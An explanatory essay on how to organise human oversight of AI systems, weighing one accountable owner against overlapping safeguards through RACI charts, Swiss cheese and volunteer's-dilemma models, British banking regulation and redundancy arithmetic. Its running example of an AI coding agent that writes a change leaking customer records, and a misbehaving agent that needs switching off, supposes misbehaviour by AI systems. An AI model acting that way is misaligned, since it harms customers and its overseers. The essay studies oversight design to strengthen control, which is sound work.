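# One accountable owner or overlapping safeguards in AI oversight

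## What an owner is, what a layer is, and why they seem to conflict

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Organisations that arrange this oversight draw on two older principles. Accountability, from management practice, gives each task or risk one identifiable person who must answer for it. Redundancy, from safety engineering, places several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that one safeguard can fail without harm. The two principles are in tension because people who share a safeguard may each leave it to the others, but assigning it to one person makes it depend on that person.

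A current definition of oversight includes both an owner and layers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when they see reason to. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to designate particular people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight is also often "distributed". For example, an operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers study how the system behaves over time. The paper judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe, not by whether an overseer is present.

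Suppose a company runs an AI coding agent, a system that writes and changes software with little human direction. An automated monitor scans what the agent does and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. A human code reviewer reads each change before it joins the company's main code, and a release approver decides whether the new version goes out to customers. While speeding up a slow search page, the agent writes a change that lets any customer read other customers' records. The monitor might flag the change, the reviewer might spot the problem, and the approver might hold back the release. The monitor, the code review and the release approval are each a safeguard, or control, which is a measure that an organisation uses to prevent, detect or stop a harm.

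### Owning a safeguard, a risk or a decision

An owner is the one named person who must answer for a safeguard, a risk or a decision. Much confusion comes from not stating which of these the person owns.

*Design, implement and evaluate your controls*, a guide from VMIA, which insures the government of the Australian state of Victoria, shows how the first two differ in a worked example. A fictional hospital faces the risk that a fire or a cyber-attack will disrupt its critical services. Anika, the building manager, owns that risk, so she is accountable for managing it, has the authority to do so, and has to know which controls exist and how well they work. Her colleague Kim owns one of those controls, the property insurance, and is responsible for keeping the policy in force and adequate. Anika is still accountable for whether all the controls together, including the insurance, keep the risk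 tolerable.

A person can also own a decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) requires a senior official to determine whether the security and privacy risk of operating a system is acceptable, and then to approve or deny its operation. The official owns that judgement, made at a particular moment on the evidence in a file, but need not run any of the safeguards.

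In the coding example, the corresponding questions are whether the monitor raises alerts when it should, whether the chance of a data leak is low enough, and whether it was right to ship last Tuesday's version. The answers can differ, because the monitor can work as designed while records leak by a route it does not cover. The monitor's owner has then done nothing wrong, but the owner of the risk has to explain why no safeguard covered that route. A demand for "a named owner for the AI system" does not specify which of these people the company must name.

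Official sources define ownership differently. The Australian Department of Finance's *Element 5*, a guidance sheet for federal officials, calls risk owners "accountable" and control owners only "responsible", while VMIA calls both accountable. The department's glossary also defines a "shared risk" as one with no single owner, because more than one entity is exposed to it or can significantly influence it.

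A common management tool, the responsibility chart or RACI chart, clearly separates being accountable from being responsible. Its rows list tasks or decisions and its columns list roles. In *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, Smith and Erwin define the responsible person (R) as "the doer" of the task, and they let several people share that part. The accountable person (A) is ultimately answerable for the result and has the power to say yes or no. People who are consulted (C) give their views before the decision, and people who are informed (I) hear of it afterwards. Their first rule is that every row must have exactly one A. Without an A, they write, there is "no personal consequence when the job doesn't get done". For example, five engineers might share responsibility for reviewing the agent's code changes, while only the head of their team is accountable for whether the reviews catch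 what they should.

They also advise that authority should accompany accountability, so a company shouldn't hold a reviewer accountable for bad code that the reviewer had no power to block. They recommend that a chart list roles instead of personal names, so that it stays valid even if everyone in it changes jobs. An owner in the strict sense is then whoever holds the role at the time, and the company needs a record of who that was.

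Guides to responsibility charting caution even against sharing the work. Smith and Erwin suggest asking, when a row has many R's, whether the task will get done at all. The *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) discourages a second R in any row and offers a small "r" for helpers. Assigning two people to the same check can therefore look prudent to a safety engineer but like a drafting mistake to someone reading a responsibility chart.

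### Layers and overlap

A layer is one of several safeguards against the same harm. Layers overlap, or are redundant, when two or more of them could each stop that harm without the others. Defence in depth is the policy of relying on several layers because each will sometimes fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its rules for power plants on this policy. The NRC's *Defense in depth* describes multiple independent and redundant layers, arranged so that the plant never relies exclusively on any one, however robust. The NRC (2016) gives the example of installing several pumps where one would do, and lists independence as a separate principle, since two pumps on one power supply can stop together. One formulation that the NRC cites extends "layers of overlapping provisions" to organisational and behavioural safeguards as well as equipment.

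The standard picture of layered safeguards is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. The psychologist James Reason used it in *Human error* (2000) to explain accidents in medicine and other hazardous work. Each defence is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, but harm occurs when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are what Reason calls active failures, the slips and violations of people doing the work, such as a reviewer who skims a change late on a Friday. Others are latent conditions, which result from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. For example, a manager creates a latent condition by doubling the number of changes each reviewer must read.

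People who use the Swiss cheese model draw different advice from it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) reports a survey of 85 professionals, mostly in health-care policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole and only 32 per cent chose adding a slice, though both answers fit the model. The sample was small and self-selected. Plugging a hole is a job for whoever looks after that slice, and adding a slice is redundancy, so the model supports having owners as much as it supports having layers.

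Safeguards on the same risk overlap only if one can stand in for another that fails. VMIA's fictional hospital controls its fire risk with fire-safety training, smoke alarms and property insurance, but the insurance pays for damage after a fire and cannot stand in for an alarm that fails to sound. Similarly, if the coding agent's release approver only confirms that a reviewer has signed off, the approval cannot stop anything the reviewer missed, and the company has one human layer where its procedures show two. Gaube and colleagues use "layer" more loosely, for real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the AI system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight of whether it meets regulations and contracts. A hospital radiologist who corrects one faulty AI report and a designer who watches for a slow decline in accuracy do different jobs, so neither can stand in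 for the other.

### What sharing can do to effort

Unlike pumps, people may work less hard when someone else is doing the same job. Social psychologists have three terms for this that are easy to confuse.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less obliged to act when others could act too. Researchers can measure this feeling by asking people about it. In *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco had group members divide the responsibility for an outcome among everyone in the group, partly to learn whether each member's share keeps shrinking as groups grow. At worst, nobody acts. For example, the reviewer might notice a strange database query, assume that the monitor's operators have seen it too, and say nothing.

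The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to act, or act more slowly, when others are present or share the task. The Decision Lab's reference article *Diffusion of Responsibility* presents diffusion as the process underlying the effect. In a software company, the delay may matter more than silence. A reviewer might wait two days to see whether anybody else reports the query, then report it on Thursday, a day after the release went out.

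Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, part of an open textbook, traces research on the effect to the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who studied horses and oxen first and then human labourers. A reviewer who loafs still reads every change on time, but less closely. Of the three, this is the hardest to see from outside, because the record shows a completed review. It is also the closest match to routine checking, because it needs no emergency and no moment of choice, whereas the classic bystander experiments put people in front of an apparent emergency that nobody had assigned to them.

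### The two worries

The first worry is that when safeguards overlap, nobody feels bound to act. If a monitor checks the work before the reviewer and an approver checks it after, the reviewer can assume the others will catch a missed flaw, and they can assume the same. If each layer weakens because the others exist, three layers may stop fewer flaws than the company expects, and in the extreme case fewer than one attentive person would.

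*AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a 2026 column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, reports three answers that managers and lawyers give when discussing who is responsible for AI risk: they have a committee, the IT department says it's fine, or they trust their people. The columnist complains that committees deliberate and recommend but seldom take on the risk as their own. These are one person's impressions from meetings, and they describe missing owners more than careless checking. Gaube and colleagues offer a more telling case, because owners had been appointed. They documented the oversight of an AI system that scores recorded job interviews, and writing down roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. This exercise on paper could expose a gap in the design but not show how the two overseers would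 behave. It does suggest that appointing people is not enough if their duties are not clearly separated.

The second worry is that a single owner becomes a single point of failure and lets the other layers lapse. The owner may be ill, overworked or wrong. Reason observes that the best people often make the worst mistakes, so choosing an excellent owner does not solve this problem. Naming an owner can also cause the diffusion of responsibility it was supposed to fix. Once the company makes one person accountable for preventing data leaks, the reviewer and the approver have a reason to treat leaks as somebody else's job, and the finance director has a reason to ask why the company still pays for three safeguards.

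That finance director can find some help in ordinary guidance on controls. The Australian Department of Finance's questions for designing a control include whether it is necessary, since another control may already do the same thing. An engineer would call that other control a backup. The department also tells officials to assess controls together as a system, much as one would judge a car's brakes and airbags together, and to treat a control as critical if it is the only barrier against the risk. But an official under pressure to save money can ask whether each control is necessary, one at a time, and never assess them together.

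The two principles are compatible. "One owner per safeguard" limits how many people answer for each safeguard, not how many safeguards protect against each risk. The responsibility chart can have only one A in each row, but it can have as many rows as the company likes. A company that wants two separate readings of the same code can give each reading its own row and its own A. Likewise, a company can require at least two layers for every serious risk and still name an owner for each layer.

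A company can obey both rules and still face the second worry in full. Suppose one overworked manager owns the monitor, the code review and the release approval. Each safeguard has exactly one owner and the risk has three safeguards, yet all three decay if that manager stops paying attention. The University of Washington's *RACI Instructions* (2024) includes a check for charts like this, where one person holds all the A's, though the check is meant to catch project bottlenecks rather than safety problems.

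If the conflict is real, it lies in behaviour, incentives and budgets. Reviewers may read less closely if they know a monitor runs before their review, and colleagues may stop looking for a risk once it has an owner. An owner has reason to maintain the backups if they expect to be blamed for a leak, but reason to neglect them if their bonus depends on shipping quickly. The company also pays for the monitor and the reviewer every month, but sees the benefit of having both only when one of them fails, which is rare.

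## The case for one accountable owner

Supporters of a single owner argue first that shared responsibility gives each person an incentive to wait. Suppose the monitor's operator, the code reviewer and the release approver all suspect that the coding agent's change leaks customer records. Any of them could hold back the release, but whoever does so causes a delay, annoys colleagues and looks foolish if the suspicion is wrong, so each would rather leave it to the others. Once the company has named one of them as the person who must act on suspected leaks, that person has no excuse for waiting.

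Having one accountable owner also helps people outside the company. A customer whose records leaked, or a regulator investigating the leak, can question someone who has to know the answers. The owner can also be sanctioned personally. A fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders, who never saw the code, but a manager who could lose a bonus or a career over a leak has a motive to prevent one and some means of doing so.

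### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann put the argument about incentives into mathematical form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his model, N people see the same problem. Any one of them can solve it at a personal loss c, and if at least one does, everybody receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything. Each person chooses without knowing what the others will do.

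A person alone always acts, because b is greater than c. For a group, the usual way to solve the model is to find a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone follows the same strategy and nobody could do better by changing theirs. Let q be the chance that any one person waits. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b unless all N − 1 others wait too, so they can expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better choice. So q^(N−1) = c/b, and the chance that all N people wait is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

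With a cost one tenth as large as the benefit (c/b = 0.1), the results are:

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

As the group grows further, the chance that nobody acts rises towards 10 per cent, because each new person gives the others more reason to wait.

The model also has N equilibria, one for each person, in which that person always acts and the rest never do, but nobody knows which of them the group is in. Naming an owner settles this, so the owner acts because no one else will, and the others can safely leave it alone. The owner does no worse than in the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone expects b − c, and everybody else gains c. An appointment can therefore help even if the company never punishes anyone.

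Punishment matters when acting isn't worth it to the person responsible for it. The benefit of stopping a leak goes mostly to customers, while the release approver has to defend the delay. If the approver's own share of the benefit is smaller than c, the approver will not act, whether or not others could also act. A penalty for failing to act can make acting worthwhile, but the company can impose one only if it knows whose job it was.

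The model's support for a single owner is limited because it assumes that everyone has already seen the problem and that one act is enough to solve it. Much of AI oversight consists of noticing problems. An owner who overlooks one leak in five leaves 20 per cent of leaks unattended, which is far worse than the 7.7 per cent for ten hesitant colleagues who have all seen the leak. Diekmann's players also cannot talk to each other, while a reviewer can usually message the approver. The model is a good argument for naming one person to act on a suspected leak, but not for having only one person look for leaks.

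### When only one person could have prevented the outcome

A more recent argument concerns what investigators can conclude after something goes wrong. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) ask which ways of making a decision never leave two people responsible for the same result. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it occurred, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. This definition rests on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao take the principle from a 1969 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it to argue against it.

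"Responsible" here means having had the power to prevent something, as distinct from doing the work or having to answer for it. In a small decision tree for the coding example, the reviewer either rejects the agent's change, which ends the process, or passes it to the approver, who either holds it or ships it.

| Path through the tree | Result | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|---|
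| Reviewer rejects | Held back | Nobody |
| Reviewer passes, approver holds | Held back | Approver |
| Reviewer passes, approver ships | Shipped | Reviewer and approver |

If the leaky version ships, the reviewer and the approver are both responsible, because either could have stopped it. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame". If the reviewer rejects a good change, nobody is responsible for the lost release. The reviewer could not have guaranteed the release, because the approver might have held it, and the approver never had a say. This is a responsibility gap, an outcome that no single person had the power to prevent.

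Their main theorem covers procedures in which people act in turn and know what has happened so far. Any such procedure that never makes two people responsible for the same outcome must be an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however it unfolds, there is a point at which one person can secure any of the possible outcomes alone. If only two people take part, one of them must have that power from the start. The software company could meet this condition by making the review advisory, so that the approver alone decides. With three people, it could have a team leader send each change to either a database specialist or an interface specialist, who then decides alone whether to ship it. The team leader would not control that decision.

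The main idea of the proof is that the last person on a path with a real choice is responsible for what follows, because that person could have chosen differently. Anyone else who could have ruled out that outcome earlier is responsible too. For only one person to be responsible, nothing that others do earlier may narrow the options, so whoever chooses last must be free to choose any outcome. The full proof first reduces each tree to the smallest equivalent one.

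An elected dictatorship does not guarantee that only one person is responsible. Under the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator by this definition, because whatever the President does, it can block a bill or pass it by overriding a veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, either of them could have made it law.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure for a yes-or-no decision has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The result also covers people who act at the same moment. For example, to launch American Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart simultaneously after the President gives the order. If the missiles fly, the President and both officers could each have prevented it. If one officer refuses,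 none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. In another example, a university dean hands an awkward decision to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, because none of them could have settled it alone. The dean could have, and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. Many managers who set up AI committees are in the same position as the dean.

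The theorem about diffusion describes a trade-off for companies that want overlapping safeguards, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. If harm gets past two overlapping layers, the people running them both count as responsible, since either could have stopped it. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that if two people could each prevent a harm when acting at the same time, they can still each do so when acting in sequence. These proofs do not cover how carefully anyone reads the code, so they do not show that overlapping safeguards make people careless. That would be diffusion in the psychologists' sense, and a reviewer may read every line closely while knowing that an approver comes next. But the theorems do show that, where safeguards overlap, investigators cannot find a single culprit just by asking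 who could have stopped the harm, so a company that wants one person to answer for a leak has to appoint that person in advance.

The definition has other limits. It counts only strategies that guarantee prevention, so a reviewer who could have made a leak 90 per cent less likely, but not impossible, bears no responsibility. A majority vote by paper ballot escapes the theorem about diffusion, but only because no voter can guarantee a result, so nobody is responsible when the vote goes badly. The theorem also treats every outcome alike, whereas Jiang and Naumov look only at responsibility for outcomes that break a rule. They conclude that many non-trivial procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion. However, computer scientists expect no fast general method for checking whether a given procedure does so, even when each person acts only once and in a fixed order. A company with dozens of interacting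 checks therefore could not count on an automatic test to find where nobody, or more than one person, had the power to prevent a harm.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British banking has tried to decide in advance who is accountable when something goes wrong. In 2012, after traders at several banks manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. In its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It recommended that banks assign each key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would know in advance that they had to answer for it.

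The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run it. As of early 2026, firms needed a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Most other employees must follow conduct rules.

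According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area defined by the manager's statement of responsibilities. The breach alone does not make the manager liable. Parliament originally legislated to make managers show that they had taken reasonable steps. The government abandoned that idea in 2015, so the regulator now has to show that a manager failed to take them.

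The case of TSB Bank shows how the test works for technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which failed. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Abarca's senior management role covered the outsourcing of the work to Sabis, a company in the same group as TSB. The PRA found that relying on a supplier's assurances was not enough, and that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the outsourcing adequately, such as checking whether Sabis and its subcontractors were ready.

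The case helps supporters of named owners because the PRA could start from the person whose job was to oversee the supplier, rather than having to work out which of the many people on the project had caused the failure. However, the sanction came five years after the failure and was only about one six-hundredth of the fine on the bank.

Evidence that the regime changes behaviour consists mostly of opinions. When the PRA evaluated it in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey could not show whether customers suffered less harm. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a government consultation, in which a large majority wanted the certification rules removed from legislation and several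 called the certificate a formality. A small minority argued that certification supports a culture of individual accountability below the top level.

The government decided in April 2026 to lighten the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. It plans to remove certification from the statute and leave any replacement to the regulators. It also plans to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, though these managers will have the same duties as before. The regulators will write their own rules on statements of responsibilities to replace the detailed statutory ones. Most of this needs an act of Parliament, which the government has promised "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

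These changes keep one person accountable but could weaken the records of who that person is. Respondents told HM Treasury that updating a statement for temporary delegation or interim cover was disproportionate, and several suggested keeping internal records of minor changes instead. That would save work, but if an AI system fails while a manager is on leave, an investigator will want to know who was in charge. Some respondents also warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave gaps or overload the remaining managers.

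### Applying the regime to AI

Britain has no AI-specific rules for financial firms, so its regulators rely on this regime to determine who is responsible for AI. Technology's Legal Edge (2024), a law blog, reported that by April 2024 the FCA's position was that a senior manager responsible for a business area at a larger firm is also responsible for the use of AI in it. The regulators have declined to create a separate senior role for AI.

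A single AI tool can therefore have several accountable managers. Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally answers for technology, and the chief risk officer, who normally answers for the firm's risk controls. But if an insurer uses AI to settle claims, the manager in charge of claims answers for how customers fare, and the lawyers doubt that this manager could avoid responsibility by pointing to the other two. This is compatible with single ownership as long as each manager owns something different, in this case the technology, the risk controls and the handling of claims. Problems arise if nobody has written down where one manager's responsibility ends, and the lawyers advise firms to record this in the maps of management responsibilities that they already keep.

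Members of Parliament were not satisfied that managers knew what the regime required of them. The FCA had told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that individuals in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. In its report of 20 January 2026, the committee concluded that the regulators were doing too little about the risks of AI. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The law firm Linklaters was less enthusiastic about new standards. It thought they would overlap with extensive existing rules and that firms would have to treat them as rules in their own right.

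The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026, well before the committee's deadline. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, contact with the industry and testing programmes. According to a briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), governance and accountability is one of the guidance's three main subjects, and firms should be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations".

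The FCA followed this on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI systems that can act with some independence. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use such systems. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn that the FCA is preparing to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. Until it brings a case against an individual, though, managers will have to infer what counts as a reasonable step with AI from older cases such as TSB's.

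Many companies outside British finance have no comparable duty to name anyone. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 514 chief information security officers by IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. Asked who was primarily accountable for AI governance at their companies, between 15 and 19 per cent said that no single executive was, and the share was similar at small, midsize and large companies. Where one executive was accountable, it was most often the security chief at companies with revenue under $1 billion, the chief information officer at those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a chief AI officer or head of AI at the largest.

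These figures describe what security chiefs believe, and some may not know of an owner elsewhere in the company. Still, if the head of security cannot name the accountable executive, a customer or regulator probably cannot either.

### Cruise in October 2023

An accident in San Francisco shows what can happen when many people know something and nobody makes sure the right outsider hears it. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

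Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and published their report in January 2024. They found that more than 100 employees, including people in senior management and in the legal, safety and government affairs teams, knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials on 3 October. In those meetings Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video of the accident and relied on it to show what had happened. Poor internet connections hampered the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise told the officials plainly that the car had dragged the woman.

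This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, with a hundred people who could have spoken up at some personal sacrifice. But most of them were not in the meetings and had every reason to think their colleagues would mention the most important fact about the accident. Nobody at Cruise seems to have felt a duty to confirm afterwards that each agency had understood what happened. A named owner for disclosure would have had that duty. The lawyers blamed a lack of coordination, but also poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. An owner who shared that attitude might have stayed silent too. So the case is better evidence that widespread knowledge does not lead to disclosure than that one owner would have ensured it.

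California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. The chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives in December. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the US road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. Two months later it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is a reason for caution about the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise had commissioned and paid for. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and then absorbed the rest of Cruise into its own work on driver assistance.

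### Owners who cannot see or stop the harm

An accountable owner is of little use without the knowledge and power to prevent harm, and AI makes both harder to get. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex and opaque AI tools. Expert advice may not help when a supplier keeps its tool's workings secret.

The lawyers describe a manager who approves an AI tool for handling customers' cases. The tool has tested well, but advisers have warned that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons nobody can yet fix. Mitigation measures are in place but imperfect. The tool cuts the average time to a decision from a month to two days, and in 95 per cent of cases customers get the same result as before. In the other 5 per cent it fails badly and causes serious harm. The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager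 is not personally culpable, but they consider the point arguable under the current rules.

Supporters of single ownership can reply that the reasonable steps test concerns the manager's conduct and does not require perfect foresight. A manager who cannot inspect a tool can still test it on past cases, restrict it to low-stakes decisions, watch the results and switch it off when they go wrong. In the lawyers' example, the hard question would be how quickly the manager noticed the failing 5 per cent and how they responded. The TSB case supports this reply, since the PRA expected the chief information officer to make sure that the bank checked whether the supplier was ready, not to run the supplier's systems.

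That reply assumes that the owner can refuse or withdraw the tool. If the chief executive has already signed the contract and the manager is not allowed to delay the launch or switch the tool off, the manager may have no reasonable option except to object. The appointment can therefore prevent failures only if the company follows Smith and Erwin's advice that authority should accompany accountability. The owner also needs to know how to prevent a failure. In their work on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao discuss a game in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. Bob could have drawn the other straw, but it would be odd to blame him for the result because he could not have known which was which. They therefore hold a person responsible only if the person could have prevented the outcome and knew how. If a company puts a manager in Bob's position, it can blame the manager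 after a failure, perhaps as a scapegoat, even though the manager did not know how to prevent it.

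## The case for overlapping safeguards

Even an owner with full authority and good information will miss some faults, so people who favour overlapping safeguards conclude that protection against a serious risk should never depend on one person or device. The political scientist Martin Landau took this principle from engineering and applied it to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when experts on public administration regarded two agencies doing the same work as wasteful.

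Landau begins with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought government needed the same protection. The law professor Michael Doran recounts in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) that Landau named the defence departments, the intelligence services and the antipoverty programmes as places where overlap might let the whole system "sustain severe local injuries and still function creditably".

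Landau also argued that duplication helps people find out that something is wrong. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on a blog about American defence procurement, quotes his warning that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". Code review shows why. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same code and each finds 70 faults, with 49 faults on both lists. The second reviewer found 49 of the first reviewer's 70, or 70 per cent. If the two work independently, the second probably found about 70 per cent of all the faults, so there are about 100. Between them they have found 91, which leaves about nine. With a single reviewer, the company would have a list of 70 faults and no idea how many were missing. (If both reviewers tend to overlook the same faults, their lists will overlap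 more and the estimate of what is left will be too low.)

### What another checker adds

Suppose one reviewer finds 70 per cent of the faults in the coding agent's work. A second reviewer of equal skill, working independently, finds 70 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent, so the pair finds 91 per cent. A third finds 70 per cent of the remaining 9 per cent, which brings the total to 97.3 per cent. In general, if each of n independent reviewers misses a share m of the faults, together they miss a share mⁿ.

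Landau did a similar calculation for a system that fails one time in 100. Two such systems fail together one time in 10,000, and three one time in a million. He drew on a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts. Without backups, small risks add up. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a process with 100 steps that must all work, which succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time even though each step is 99 per cent reliable.

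These sums assume that the two reviewers miss faults independently of each other. If the faults that the first reviewer misses are harder than average, the second might find only 40 per cent of them, and the pair would find 82 per cent instead of 91, which is still more than the 70 per cent that one reviewer finds alone. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's, argued that parallel systems need not be completely independent to improve reliability. But if the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the company pays for a second review that finds no additional faults.

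*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, therefore distinguishes defence in depth from simple duplication. It recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or component cannot defeat them all. In the coding example, the reviewer could read the code while the monitor checks the database's logs to see which records the new software fetches. The logs might clearly show a fault that is hard to see in the code.

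### Buses, trains and an earthquake

*Redundancy in Public Transit* (Bendor, 1980) tested Landau's idea on American cities. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rail agency offered overlapping services. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while the trains had mechanical trouble and labour disputes of their own. Because the two agencies were almost completely independent, a failure in one did not impair the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either service alone.

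In Washington, DC, a single agency ran both buses and trains and did better than Bendor expected. He gave most of the credit to its conservative technical design, which suggests that a sound design can partly substitute for a backup. However, the agency's managers paid too little attention to its old buses, which were in poor condition. Comparing two cities cannot separate the effect of overlap from their other differences, but the Bay Area is at least an example of the mechanism working outside engineering.

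The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake again tested the Bay Area's overlapping routes. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the lesson from the Loma Prieta earthquake* says these routes protected the region from a much worse disaster, while Santa Cruz suffered partly because it had no such alternatives. Nobody had planned the overlap as a precaution; the usual design rule was to build just enough capacity for the expected traffic.

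### Missed harms and needless stops

A checker can also stop something harmless. If every checker can block a change to the code, then no change goes out until all of them agree, so each new checker prevents some harm and also holds up some good work. Suppose each checker stops 70 per cent of harmful changes and, by mistake, 5 per cent of good ones. If they work independently, the results depend on who has to agree:

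| Arrangement | Harmful changes stopped | Good changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 70% | 5% |
| Two checkers, either can stop a change | 91% | 9.8% |
| Three checkers, any one can stop a change | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| Two checkers, both must agree to stop a change | 49% | 0.3% |
| Three checkers, two must agree to stop a change | 78.4% | 0.7% |

Harmful changes are usually rare, so needless stops can outnumber useful ones. If the agent writes 1,000 changes a month and ten are harmful, a single checker lets through three harmful changes and holds up about 50 good ones. Three checkers, each with a veto, let through roughly one harmful change every four months but hold up about 141 good ones every month. Requiring two votes out of three does better than a single checker on both counts, though it lets through far more harmful changes than three vetoes do.

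Some layers can block a harm without blocking the whole release. For example, the company could set up its database so that it never shows one customer another customer's records, whatever the new code requests. The release could then go ahead without leaking those records. An approval is cruder because the approver has to hold back the useful parts of a release along with the dangerous one.

Requiring several people to agree before starting something dangerous is a safeguard, but requiring them to agree before stopping it can make oversight weaker. If two executives must both sign before anyone can switch off a misbehaving AI agent, and each independently recognises the danger 70 per cent of the time, the company switches it off in only 49 per cent of the cases where it should.

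The political scientist Larry Heimann analysed this trade-off at NASA, which could err by launching an unsafe space shuttle or by holding back a safe one. If every unit must approve a launch, adding a unit makes an unsafe launch less likely and a needless delay more likely. If approval from any one unit is enough, adding a unit does the opposite. Landau's advice to add redundancy is therefore incomplete until an agency has decided which error it most wants to avoid.

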